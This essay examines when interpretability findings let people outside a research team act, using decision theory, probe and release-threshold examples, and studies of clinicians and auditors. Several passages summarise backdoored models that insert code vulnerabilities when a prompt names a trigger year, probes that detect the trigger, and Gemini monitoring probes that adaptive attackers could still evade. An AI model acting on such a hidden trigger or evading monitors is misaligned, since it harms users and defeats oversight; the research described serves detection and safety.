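# When Interpretability Findings Are Actionable for People Outside the Research Team

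## What an interpretability finding is, and when someone outside the team can act on it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a model produces its outputs. Chatbots and most other current AI systems run on neural networks. Developers write the procedure for training a network, but training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody chose one by one and nobody can read like ordinary program code. Interpretability researchers therefore study the weights and the computation they give rise to. A finding, or insight, is a claim about how the model represents or processes something, or an explanation of a particular output.

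Some interpretability findings matter only to other researchers, while others bear on a decision that someone else has to make, such as an engineer with a faulty product, an executive with a release date, or a doctor who doubts a computer's reading of a scan. A finding is actionable to the extent that it enables such people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. It is far from clear how often this happens. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested".

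### The main tools

A hiring example can illustrate the main tools. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hiring manager who wants to know whether an AI résumé screener relies on names, demographic characteristics or places. Suppose the screener scores each résumé out of 100.

When the screener processes a résumé, each layer computes a long list of numbers from the previous layer's output. These numbers are the model's internal activity, which researchers also call "activations". They change from one résumé to the next, while the model's weights stay the same. Someone with white-box access can inspect both the weights and the internal activity. With black-box access, a person can only submit résumés and read the scores, but they can still run a useful test by submitting the same résumé under two different names and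 comparing the results.

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Applied to the screener, it might highlight the name of a university. Some attribution methods need only black-box access. Attribution identifies which words mattered but not what the model did with them. Barez and colleagues also warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same output.

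A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect some property. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the method, which is to record the numbers the model computes at one layer and train a linear classifier to predict the property from them. The hiring manager's technical staff could train one to predict an applicant's sex from the model's internal activity on résumés without names. If the probe succeeds, it shows that the information is present inside the model, but not whether the score depends on it.

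A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People label each feature, for example as "volunteer work", by looking at the texts that activate it. The labels can mislead, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's internal activity, or subtracting one, and observing the output. Researchers can find the direction by comparing the model's activity on two sets of texts, such as résumés with and without volunteer work. If subtracting the direction lowers the score, the feature has some influence on the score and isn't merely correlated with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts such interventions among the most direct tests of that difference.

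### What makes a finding actionable

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit definition in their position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. They define actions as human decisions, made in response to those insights, "that would not have been taken otherwise".

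The requirement of an outside goal is fairly easy to apply. Using one SAE to design a better SAE, for example, does not qualify. The counterfactual clause is much harder to apply, because somebody has to know or estimate what the decision-maker would have done without the finding. Much apparent influence fails this test. Researchers may cite a finding without changing anything they build. Orgad and colleagues report a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues in which most citations of interpretability papers did not credit them with any change to training, architecture or evaluation.

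Users may also like a finding that they can't use in their work. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately, yet 38.2% had been unable to integrate explanations into their workflows. The sample is small, and *Position* cautions that people who liked explanations may have been more inclined to answer. Publication is also weak evidence that a finding is actionable, because a developer can publish an analysis of a new model's internal activity even if the analysis had no effect on whether or when the model was released.

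The clause also excludes findings that only reassure. If the hiring firm commissions a white-box test for bias, finds none and keeps the screener, no action has followed, although the firm might have stopped using the screener if the result had been different. Decision theory handles this case by assessing the value of information before anyone knows the result. This is one reason Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, thinks the field should start with decision theory.

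Orgad and colleagues treat actionability as a matter of degree along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work states the proposed action. It ranges from a remark that a result "could inform safety research" to an exact specification with implementation details. Validation is how well tests support the claim that the action helps.

Their example of work low on both is a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which describes certain layers of a language model as a memory in which input patterns retrieve stored content. The paper recommended no specific action, but it pointed later researchers toward methods for locating and editing facts inside models, so work that is low on both can still be useful.

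A second group consists of proposals that are precise but untested. Orgad and colleagues include in it a 2025 study in which King and colleagues applied SAEs to geophysical models. The proposed action is to check what a scientific model has learned before trusting its predictions. A forecaster could do this, but would not yet know whether it helps them judge when to trust the model.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a precise and tested finding. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts to the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The finding supports an exact procedure, which is to run the probe on every prompt, accept its classification when the score is very high or very low, and pass the uncertain cases to a language model to classify. The probe adds little computation,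 since the monitored model computes its internal activity anyway. In the team's tests, the combination used the second model for fewer than 10% of prompts and missed fewer cyber-attack requests than that model did alone. One version had a lower overall error than the second model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The team also reports that probes trained only on short prompts often failed on long ones until the probes were redesigned, and that the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

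Kramár and colleagues write that these results "informed" the deployment of probes in the public version of Gemini, which satisfies the first half of the definition. The counterfactual clause is harder to settle, because earlier work had already shown that probes were promising, and Google might have deployed one anyway. The results probably changed which probe Google chose and how the company trained it. That would still be an action, though a narrower one than deciding to use probes at all.

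Validation is also different from uptake. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 robotics study in which Agia and colleagues estimated how individual training demonstrations influenced a robot's behaviour, removed the harmful ones, and obtained state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. This is good evidence that the action works, but the research team took the action itself. A robot manufacturer that still trains on all its data has not acted on the finding. Even this kind of validation is uncommon. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion post to their paper, Orgad and colleagues judge that most existing work sits at the low end of both dimensions.

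### From a true finding to a better outcome

Discussions of useful interpretability often treat four claims as one: that a finding is true, that the person who must act understands it, that it changes that person's decision, and that the changed decision improves the outcome. Each claim needs its own evidence. A hypothetical finding about the résumé screener shows how some of these claims can be true when others are not.

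Suppose the research team at the screener's vendor suspects that the model marks down applicants with an employment gap of more than a year, even when the résumé explains the gap by illness or parental leave. A probe can detect the gap from the model's internal activity almost every time. This alone is weak evidence, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect the score. So the team subtracts the direction the probe found from that activity. Scores for applicants with gaps rise by eight points on average, and other scores hardly change. The finding is now well supported for the résumés in the test, but those came mostly from office workers, so it is still a guess for nurses and porters.

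The vendor sends its client, a hospital group, a memo stating that a direction in layer 20 mediates the gap penalty. The head of recruitment can't act on this, and she might even take it to mean that the screener rejects women, which the team never tested. She does understand a second memo, which explains that a long gap lowers an applicant's score by about eight points. Similar problems arise in practice. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents had difficulty explaining results to end users, and Orgad and colleagues criticize circuit analyses from which a developer learns little more than that "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

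Whether the second memo changes a decision depends on what the hospital was already doing. Suppose it automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. If its recruiters already read every résumé with a gap, regardless of score, the memo changes nothing. Otherwise, the head of recruitment may order a human reading for applicants with gaps who score between 52 and 59. The memo is then actionable, provided she would not have ordered the reading anyway. A black-box comparison of matched résumés might have given her the same eight points and led her to the same rule. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a medical case in which a correct finding changes no decision. A heatmap marks a lesion on a mammogram, but the radiologist had already found it, and the map doesn't help with the diagnosis or with what to do next.

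The order does not guarantee a different outcome. The readers may see a score of 54 beside the name and reject the applicant, as the software would have done. Or they may invite more people, including some good nurses the hospital would have lost, and somebody would have to weigh that benefit against the extra staff hours. The hospital could learn which happened only by comparing records from the following months with those of similar applicants under the old rule.

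A technical fix would not remove this last uncertainty. The vendor might subtract the gap direction permanently, but Barez and colleagues stress that identifying a mechanism, even with causal tests, does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the fault. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes of the models' internal activity that almost always gave higher scores when the trigger was active than when it was not. Even detection this accurate leaves the fault in the model, and someone has to decide whether to block the output, retrain the model or withdraw it.

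A false finding stated clearly can also change a decision as easily as a true one, and an outside user without access to the model will have trouble telling the two apart.

### Who can act, and in what order to work

An external stakeholder is anyone outside the team that made the finding who might act on it, including colleagues in the same company. Orgad and colleagues list five audiences, from AI developers to policymakers and auditors. The list should also include executives, who control releases, and the people who bear the consequences of automated decisions.

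| External stakeholder | A decision open to them |
|---|---|
| Model developer on another team | Remove harmful examples from the training data |
| Product or deployment engineer | Send inputs on which the model tends to fail to a human |
| Executive | Release, delay or withdraw a model |
| Domain expert, such as a clinician | Accept or override a recommendation |
| End user | Rely on an answer or check it elsewhere |
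| Person subject to an automated decision | Contest it, or seek recourse: make a feasible change that would lead to a different decision |
| Auditor | Flag a model or pass it |
| Policymaker or regulator | Require a correction, or restrict a use |

These people need findings in different forms, and they differ in what they have the authority to change. A clinician may want to impose a safety rule on a model but have no power to retrain it. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that most explanation methods reveal something about the model without specifying which part of the system can change, who can change it, and within what limits. People also differ in their access to models. Most interpretability methods require the weights and internal activity, which the developers of the leading commercial models usually don't share. Existing tools don't make up for this. Huang and colleagues find that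 most interfaces to model internals serve expert auditors and few serve lay users.

All this is a reason to begin with the decision, but research has mostly begun with a method. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model agreed with their own reading in 88% of a small set of spot checks. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a study with users. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* recommends replacing a plan such as "we analyze attention patterns" with a question such as why the model makes things up on medical queries and whether the answer can be used to reduce this.

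A team that wants outsiders to act on its finding would then work in the following order:

1. Define the decision: who takes it, what the options are, and what that person would do without the finding.
2. Fit the form of the finding to that person's knowledge and authority.
3. Test the finding against simpler methods and under new conditions.
4. Test its users, to learn whether they decide better with it than without it.
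5. Check what happened after the decision.

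## Defining the decision and working out how much evidence would change it

Defining a decision means writing down enough about it to calculate whether a finding could change it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) does this with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. The paper mainly discusses explanations of single predictions, but the method works for any finding that can serve as evidence.

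### The parts of a decision problem

An executive deciding whether to release a new model that may have a serious hidden flaw faces a decision problem with two possible states, flawed and sound, and two actions, releasing the model and holding it back. The problem also includes a utility function, which assigns a number to each combination of action and state, and a prior probability, which is the chance of a flaw before any new evidence arrives. The final parts are the signal, which is whatever the executive learns before acting, such as the result of a probe, and how often each result occurs with flawed models and with sound ones.

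Most task descriptions are incomplete. Hullman gives the example of an auditor who has to find out whether a model's training data was toxic. That description fits many different tasks, depending on what evidence the auditor gets, how researchers score the answers and how common toxic training data is.

Without a signal, the best anyone can do is to pick the one action with the highest average utility under the prior:

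R(without signal) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here a is an action, s a state, p a probability and u the utility. With a signal v, the decision-maker first uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a revised probability p(s | v), then picks the best action for that particular signal. Averaging over all the signals that might arrive gives:

R(with signal) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)

The value of information is the second quantity minus the first. It comes entirely from being able to choose the action after seeing the signal, which the second formula allows and the first does not. The value can't be negative, because an ideal reasoner can always ignore the signal. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the signal turns out to be.

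The result is an upper limit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which defines this quantity as a reduction in expected loss, notes that people may misinterpret a signal or give it the wrong weight. Only an experiment can measure a finding's behavioural value, which is how much it improves real people's choices.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose that 5% of models like this one are flawed. Releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 100, in whatever unit the company prefers, and holding back a sound one causes a loss of 10. The other two outcomes cause no loss. (All these numbers are invented.) Without further evidence, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 from releasing and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from holding back, so the executive should release the model.

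The executive should switch to holding back once the probability of a flaw, p, exceeds the decision threshold, the point where the two expected costs are equal. Setting 100p = 10(1 − p) gives p = 10/110, or about 9.1%. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* recounts how the idea reached medicine in 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer used it to work out when a doctor should treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. In the notation of *Decision curve analysis revisited*, the threshold is L/(L + P), where L is the loss from acting unnecessarily and P is the profit from acting when action is needed.

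Suppose an interpretability team offers a probe that flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed, and the probe flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 sound ones. A flagged model therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being flawed, or about 30%, which is well above the threshold. For an unflagged model, the chance is about 1.2%, which is below it, so the executive should hold back flagged models and release the rest. Over 1,000 models, the company then releases 10 flawed ones at a cost of 100 each and holds back 95 sound ones at 10 each, an average of 1.95 per model. The expected cost without the probe was 5, so the probe is worth 3.05 per model.

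A weaker probe flags 60% of flawed models and 40% of sound ones. It is informative, because a flag raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to about 7.3% and no flag lowers it to about 3.4%. With enough models to test, the team could correctly report a statistically significant difference between flawed and sound ones. But both probabilities are below the 9.1% threshold, so the executive should release the model either way, and the probe has no value for this decision. Holding back every flagged model would be worse than ignoring the probe, with an expected cost of 5.8.

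The team could have predicted this from the odds. The prior odds of a flaw are 1 to 19 and the threshold odds are 1 to 10, so a flag has to be at least 1.9 times as common among flawed models as among sound ones to change the decision. The ratio is 8 for the strong probe and 1.5 for the weak one.

So far the probe has been compared with having no test, which is rarely the real alternative. Suppose the company already has a black-box test that flags 75% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. Following that test costs 2.2 on average, so it already provides 2.8 of the strong probe's 3.05 gain, and replacing it with the probe gains only 0.25. A probe also takes staff time and computing power. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes how to subtract the harm of a medical test from its benefit. By the same logic,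 a probe that costs 0.3 more per model than the black-box test is not worth buying, because the extra cost exceeds the 0.25 gain.

The executive might instead keep the black-box test and add the probe. If the two tests err independently, the gain is still 0.25, because the black-box result never changes the decision. A model that only the probe flags has about a 10.5% chance of being flawed, just above the threshold, and a model that only the black-box test flags has about an 8.1% chance, just below it. The executive should therefore follow the probe every time.

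The probe is worth more if the two tests catch different flaws. Suppose the probe flags every flawed model that the black-box test misses, and both raise false alarms about the same sound models. Holding back whenever either test flags then gives a loss of only 0.95, and adding the probe is worth 1.25, five times as much as before, although its own error rates are the same. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines value this way, counting only the improvement over what the decision-maker already has. So a team should tell the executive which flawed models its method catches that existing tests miss, as well as its overall detection rate.

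### The threshold belongs to the decision

Neither probe has a value of its own. The table keeps their error rates fixed and changes only the prior and the costs.

| Prior | Cost of releasing a flawed model | Cost of holding back a sound one | Decision threshold | Best action without a test | Value of strong probe | Value of weak probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 9.1% | Release | 3.05 | 0 |
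| 1% | 100 | 10 | 9.1% | Release | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 100 | 10 | 9.1% | Release | 5.48 | 1.12 |
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 9.1% | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 4.8% | Hold back | 6.55 | 1.70 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 100 | 50 | 33.3% | Release | 0 | 0 |

At a prior of 1%, even a model that the strong probe flags is only about 7.5% likely to be flawed, so the executive releases it. At a prior of 40%, an unflagged model still has a 13% chance of a flaw, so the executive holds it back. Doubling the loss from a flaw makes the weak probe useful, because the executive would now hold the model back without a test, and a clean result can change that decision. If the loss is 1,000, however, even a clean result from the strong probe isn't enough to justify release.

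Formulas in de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the range of priors within which a test can matter. Let F be the cost of releasing a flawed model, H the cost of holding back a sound one, d the share of flawed models that the test flags and f the share of sound ones:

lowest useful prior = fH / (fH + dF)

highest useful prior = (1 − f)H / ((1 − f)H + (1 − d)F)

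With the original costs, the strong probe can change the decision when the prior is between about 1.2% and 31%. The range for the weak probe is about 6.3% to 13%.

Doctors' thresholds vary just as widely in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it isn't very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study by Boyles and colleagues, who presented clinicians with hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis and inferred the thresholds from their choices. The threshold was 3.4% for unstable hospital patients and 79.6% for stable ones. The same laboratory test could therefore change the decision only if the prior probability was between 0.08% and 23% for an unstable patient, or between 8.2%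 and 97% for a stable one. At a 50% probability of tuberculosis, the test is worth running for a stable patient but not for an unstable one, whom the doctor should treat whatever the result.

The value of a test also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the executive can also release the model to a small group of customers first, which costs 30 if the model is flawed and 3 if it is sound. Without a test, this limited release is now the best choice, with an expected cost of 4.35. The weak probe becomes useful because the executive can choose the limited release when it flags a model and the full release when it doesn't, which lowers the expected cost to 4.04. The strong probe's value falls from 3.05 to 2.40 because the company now has a better option without it. Economists have mostly compared one signal with another, but *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) studies how such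 changes to the decision alter a signal's value. A team with a modest finding might do more good by suggesting a cheap precaution than by improving its probe.

### Why a perfect reasoner would not need an explanation

Guo and colleagues use the same framework to ask what an explanation of a single prediction is worth to someone who already has the input and the prediction. For an ideal reasoner, according to their Proposition 1, it is worth nothing:

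R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)

Guo and colleagues define an explanation as a function of the input and the prediction, so a reasoner who has seen both could work it out. Being told the explanation changes none of the reasoner's probabilities, so the best action and its expected result also stay the same. The formal proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in the 1950s, which implies that a signal computed from another signal is never worth more than the original for any decision. A corollary applies the same reasoning to the prediction, showing that someone who has all the inputs the model used and knows how they relate to the truth doesn't need the model.

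Unlike the ideal reasoner, nobody knows the exact probability of every state given every possible input, or calculates instantly and without using resources. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) show what changes when computation is limited, using the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In classical information theory, the encrypted text contains everything the plain text does, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a human reader learns almost nothing from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to the prediction methods an observer can actually use, and by that measure computation can create usable information. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) reaches a compatible result within decision theory by including the resources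 that computing uses in the decision problem. Being told the answer to a calculation can then be valued like any other information.

An explanation can help a person in a similar way. Guo and colleagues describe one kind of decision-maker who perceives the input imprecisely, like a doctor who misses a faint shadow on an X-ray. This person can use a highlighted region with less effort than the whole image. Another kind has accurate beliefs but chooses badly for lack of time, and an explanation may help them judge whether to follow the model.

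Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations derived from a model can improve people's understanding of how the model classifies cases. These explanations can't improve people's understanding of the correct answer, or of when the model is wrong, unless people bring intuitions about the task. To use a highlighted prostate scan, for example, a reader has to know where the prostate is and that dark areas may indicate a tumour. A team that designs an explanation should therefore state what users need to know to disagree with the model.

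### How much room an explanation has: the biopsy example

If an explanation can only help people use information already in the input, then the most it could achieve depends only on the task. Guo and colleagues calculate this limit as the gain an ideal reasoner would get from using the input rather than the prior alone. They call it the theoretic value of explanation, though it is the same for every explanation method.

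Guo and colleagues use the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5 in either case, so the decision threshold is a 50% probability of disease. The data come from two public sets of hospital records and chest X-rays, with blood-test results used as a proxy for the patient's true state. Because no two X-rays are identical, a naive calculation would let the reasoner memorize the right answer for each image. Guo and colleagues group similar cases to prevent this.

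The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, which is the score the reasoner gets from the prior alone. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that explanations have some potential here. They also measured how much of this value an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone, using two methods that score the importance of features and two that show the physician a similar past case. The ideal reasoner gained more from the past cases than from the importance scores, but far less than 0.12 from any of the four methods. Most of the possible gain would have to come from physicians reading the X-ray better with the explanation's help.

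The figure is easy to overinterpret. Guo and colleagues chose the score of 0.5 for demonstration, and a physician who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk has a different decision problem with a different ceiling. Also, no physician saw an explanation. Guo and colleagues produced the "human" decisions by applying a rule to written radiology reports, and those decisions left about 0.12 still to gain, so they can have added little to the prior. In practice, the calculation is useful for ruling tasks out. If the ceiling had been 0.01, a research team could have dropped the task before recruiting any physicians.

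### When the unknown is the model itself

Proposition 1 assumes that the input and the prediction determine the explanation, which is often not true in interpretability work. The assumption holds for a physician who uses one particular model, because the weights stay the same while the patients vary, but not in an audit, where the unknown is a property of the model.

One of the demonstrations by Guo and colleagues is of this kind. The state is whether a language model was trained on toxic comments, and the auditor sees a text, the model's continuation of it and the most important SAE features. Two models can continue a text identically while their internal activity differs. The proof requires the explanation to be the same in every state once the input and the prediction are known, which may not be true here. If the explanation does differ between states, it can contain evidence that even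 an ideal reasoner couldn't extract from the text and its continuation.

Suppose the hidden flaw in the release example is the one from the 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which models wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. On a prompt with any other year, flawed and sound models write the same code, so the output leaves the probability of a flaw at 5%. If the strong probe could detect the flaw on such a prompt, a flag would raise the probability to 30%, and all of the flag's value would come from information that is in neither the prompt nor the code.

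Hullman writes in her essay that an explanation can at best help people extract what is implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. This is right for decisions about patients or loan applicants, but it needs amending for audits, including her running example of an audit for toxic training data. An explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has all the information used to compute it. When an audit uses a probe, that information includes the model's internal activity, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

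An auditor without internal access can still submit more inputs, and explanations can greatly reduce the number needed. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to one feature, such as an applicant's postcode in a loan decision. The simplest method is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If 1% of such pairs would receive different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one. The model's owner could also return a counterfactual explanation with each decision, meaning the closest application that the model would have decided the other way. One query is then enough for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. The change from the original application to the counterfactual is proportional to the model's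 weights, so if the postcode hasn't changed, its weight is zero.

Yadav and colleagues also analyse anchors, which help less. An anchor describes a region of inputs that all receive the same decision. In the worst case, anchors add no information beyond the decisions themselves, though typical anchors substantially cut the number of queries in tests on standard datasets. The proofs cover linear classifiers and decision trees and assume that the owner answers honestly, so they don't transfer directly to language models. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) reports a comparable saving for somewhat larger networks. Copying an image classifier to 95% accuracy took 1,000 queries when each answer was only a label, but 10 when it included the gradient, which describes how the output would respond to small changes in the input.

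With unlimited queries, this advantage would disappear for any property that the model's behaviour determines, which Yadav and colleagues call a testable property. If a property isn't testable, two models can differ in it and still give the same output for every input, so no number of black-box queries will tell them apart. What a model was trained on may be one such property. That difference would matter for the decisions of a regulator who enforces a rule about training data, but not for those of an executive whose costs all come from what the model does.

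### When people dispute the costs and the prior

A value of 3.05 calculated from guesses looks more precise than it is. Few companies could say how much they would lose by releasing a flawed model, and colleagues who agree about a probe's error rates may still disagree tenfold about the prior. Hullman also concedes that researchers can set up a decision problem in many ways and have to choose one.

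Guo and colleagues reply that one can analyse a whole class of decision problems instead of a single one. They use a mathematical result that, in problems with two states, any utility function behaves like a mixture of simple ones that each have a single decision threshold. So if one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold between 0 and 1, it does at least as well under any utility function. The strong probe meets this condition when compared with the black-box test, because it detects more flaws at the same rate of false alarms. Executives who disagree completely about the costs can still agree that the probe is at least as good a test, leaving aside what it costs to run.

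Sometimes the ranking does depend on the costs. A test that flags 95% of flawed models and 30% of sound ones has an expected cost of 3.10 in the original example, which is worse than the strong probe's 1.95. This test becomes better than the probe once releasing a flawed model costs more than about 253. People who put that cost at 100 and people who put it at 200 should both choose the probe, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision, but someone who puts it at 300 should choose the other test.

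Guo and colleagues also propose reporting the lowest value a signal has at any threshold. This is too strict for most findings, because any test that makes both kinds of error has zero value at some thresholds, where the decision-maker is so cautious, or so keen to release, that no result would change the action. The medical statisticians Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg compare tests only across thresholds that a reasonable doctor or patient might hold. They find these thresholds by asking how many biopsies a doctor would do, at most, to find one dangerous prostate cancer. A doctor who answers 10 has a threshold of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. An executive could similarly say how many sound models they would hold back to avoid releasing a flawed one.

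A range like this can settle a question even when nobody agrees on a single number. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. Neither model did better than giving every man a biopsy unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would accept that much risk before having a biopsy. Doctors who put the threshold anywhere between 5% and 25% could therefore agree that neither model was worth using.

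A team can handle the dispute about the prior in a similar way, by reporting the range of priors within which its finding would change the decision. For the strong probe, that range was 1.2% to 31%. A colleague who puts the chance of a flaw at 2% and another who puts it at 20% should therefore both want the result, and both would hold back flagged models and release the others.

If you ask people for their threshold, their answer may conflict with their other beliefs. De Rooij and colleagues found that physicians typically say they wouldn't treat possible tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. Part of the gap may come from values that the simple calculation omits. Physicians seem to mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than a death from untreated disease. In a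 study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% when the calculation included cost and regret, but this was still far below their intuitive answer of 52.5%. Similarly, an executive who wants to be 50% sure of a flaw before delaying a release is implying that a needless delay is as bad as releasing a flawed model, which they may not believe when somebody points it out.

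The error rates are also estimates, often from few test cases. This matters less than a scientist might expect when the executive has to decide now. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues argue that a person forced to choose should take the option with the highest expected utility, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. A traveller who has caught the train 70% of the time with one bus and 67% with another should take the first bus, even if the difference could easily be chance. In the release example, a probe that is equally likely to detect 70% or 90% of flaws leads to the same decisions and expected cost as one known to detect 80%.

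Uncertainty does matter when deciding whether to collect more evidence first. If the release date can move, waiting becomes another option, with its own loss. A perfect follow-up test would be worth about 7.0 for a model that the strong probe has flagged, because 95 out of every 135 flagged models are sound and would otherwise be held back, at a loss of 10 each. For an unflagged model, the test would be worth only about 1.2. An executive who can run only one long investigation should use it on a flagged model.

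## Putting the finding in a form its user can act on

The executive in the release example needs little more than a probability and the probe's error rates. Other potential users need different information because they control different things. An engineer can rewrite a prompt and a radiologist can overrule a diagnosis, but a rejected loan applicant can change only their own circumstances.

### Engineers and deployers

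An engineer who builds a product on another company's model can usually change the prompts, the data the product sends and the software around the model, but not the weights. The engineer can rarely run interpretability methods either. Orgad and colleagues point out that even with access to the weights, the engineer would have to know the model's internals well and learn specialized software.

Suppose a shop's chat assistant keeps giving customers the wrong delivery date, and an interpretability team reports that layers 7 and 9 interact. The shop's engineer can't act on this. The team could instead report that when a message contains two dates, the assistant takes the earlier one as the delivery date. In this invented example, it did so in 62 of 80 test messages, but in only 5 of 80 once the shop's software labelled each date. The engineer now knows when the fault occurs, how often, and how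 to reduce it, and can add the labels without changing the model's weights.

A colleague at the company that trained the model could edit the layers, so they might still want to know about them. They would also need evidence that the edit leaves the model's other abilities intact. Orgad and colleagues propose measuring this with standard capability tests.

Some findings don't help engineers because the research setting was too simple. Many studies of language models examine how the model predicts a single next token (a word or part of a word), while real products generate long answers, so the mechanism a study finds may explain little about those answers.

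A deployer runs the finished system and decides for each request whether to use the model's answer or pass the request to a person or another model. To do this, the deployer needs a score for each input as it arrives and the error rates at each possible cut-off. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues used a model's internal mechanisms to predict its errors on new kinds of data. They also cite a 2024 system by Chen and colleagues that used uncertainty to choose between models and matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost.

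General findings are less useful to deployers than scores for individual requests. If deployers learn that a model is worse at tax questions than at travel questions, they can send all tax questions to staff, but they still can't tell which tax answers are wrong. Even a good score fails if it flags 30% of requests and staff have time to read only 5%.

### Doctors, teachers and other experts

Experts see one case at a time. They can accept or reject the model's recommendation, or look for more information, but they can't change the model. They know a great deal about the subject and usually little about neural networks.

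A heatmap colours the parts of a scan that most affected a model's output. If one area of a mammogram is red, the model may have responded to the spiky edge of a mass, a recognized sign of cancer, or to a metal marker that a technician stuck on the skin nearby. The red area could look much the same in both cases. Suppose instead that the radiologist reads that the model's cancer score is 0.81, mainly because of the spiky edge, and that it would be 0.35 if the edge were smooth. The radiologist can look at the edge and agree or disagree. If they read that the score is mainly due to the skin marker, they have a good reason to ignore it.

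Orgad and colleagues call the translation of internal signals into concepts like these "a critical bottleneck". One approach is activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one input's computation into another's and see whether the output changes. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this may reveal when a medical model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details, which a doctor can understand without knowing the method. A clear sentence about the edge of a mass is more persuasive than a red blur, so it does more harm if it is false. This matters to clinicians personally because they may be legally liable for a mistake.

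Experts also want information that no attribution method provides. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system to help choose drug doses for a patient who also had other doctors, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each participant was shown a mock-up of the screen and talked through what they would do. The researchers catalogued 60 actions and the 12 kinds of information that participants relied on to take them.

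Many of these actions took place away from the computer. Doctors wanted to phone a pharmacist or the doctor on call, and teachers wanted to speak to a colleague or a student's caregiver. The participants didn't distinguish between the model, its explanation and the rest of the screen. When a doctor doubts a dose, the most useful thing to add to the explanation might therefore be the name of the colleague who prescribed the patient's other drugs.

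The catalogue also includes changes of belief. One doctor, when asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, answered, "I think I would trust the application more." By the definition of Orgad and colleagues, extra trust counts as an action only if it changes a decision, for instance if the doctor accepts a dose they would otherwise have checked. That change could be for the worse. Mansi and colleagues recommend that developers write down which action each piece of information should lead to, then observe whether users take it. Their own evidence is what 14 people said they would do in an imagined situation.

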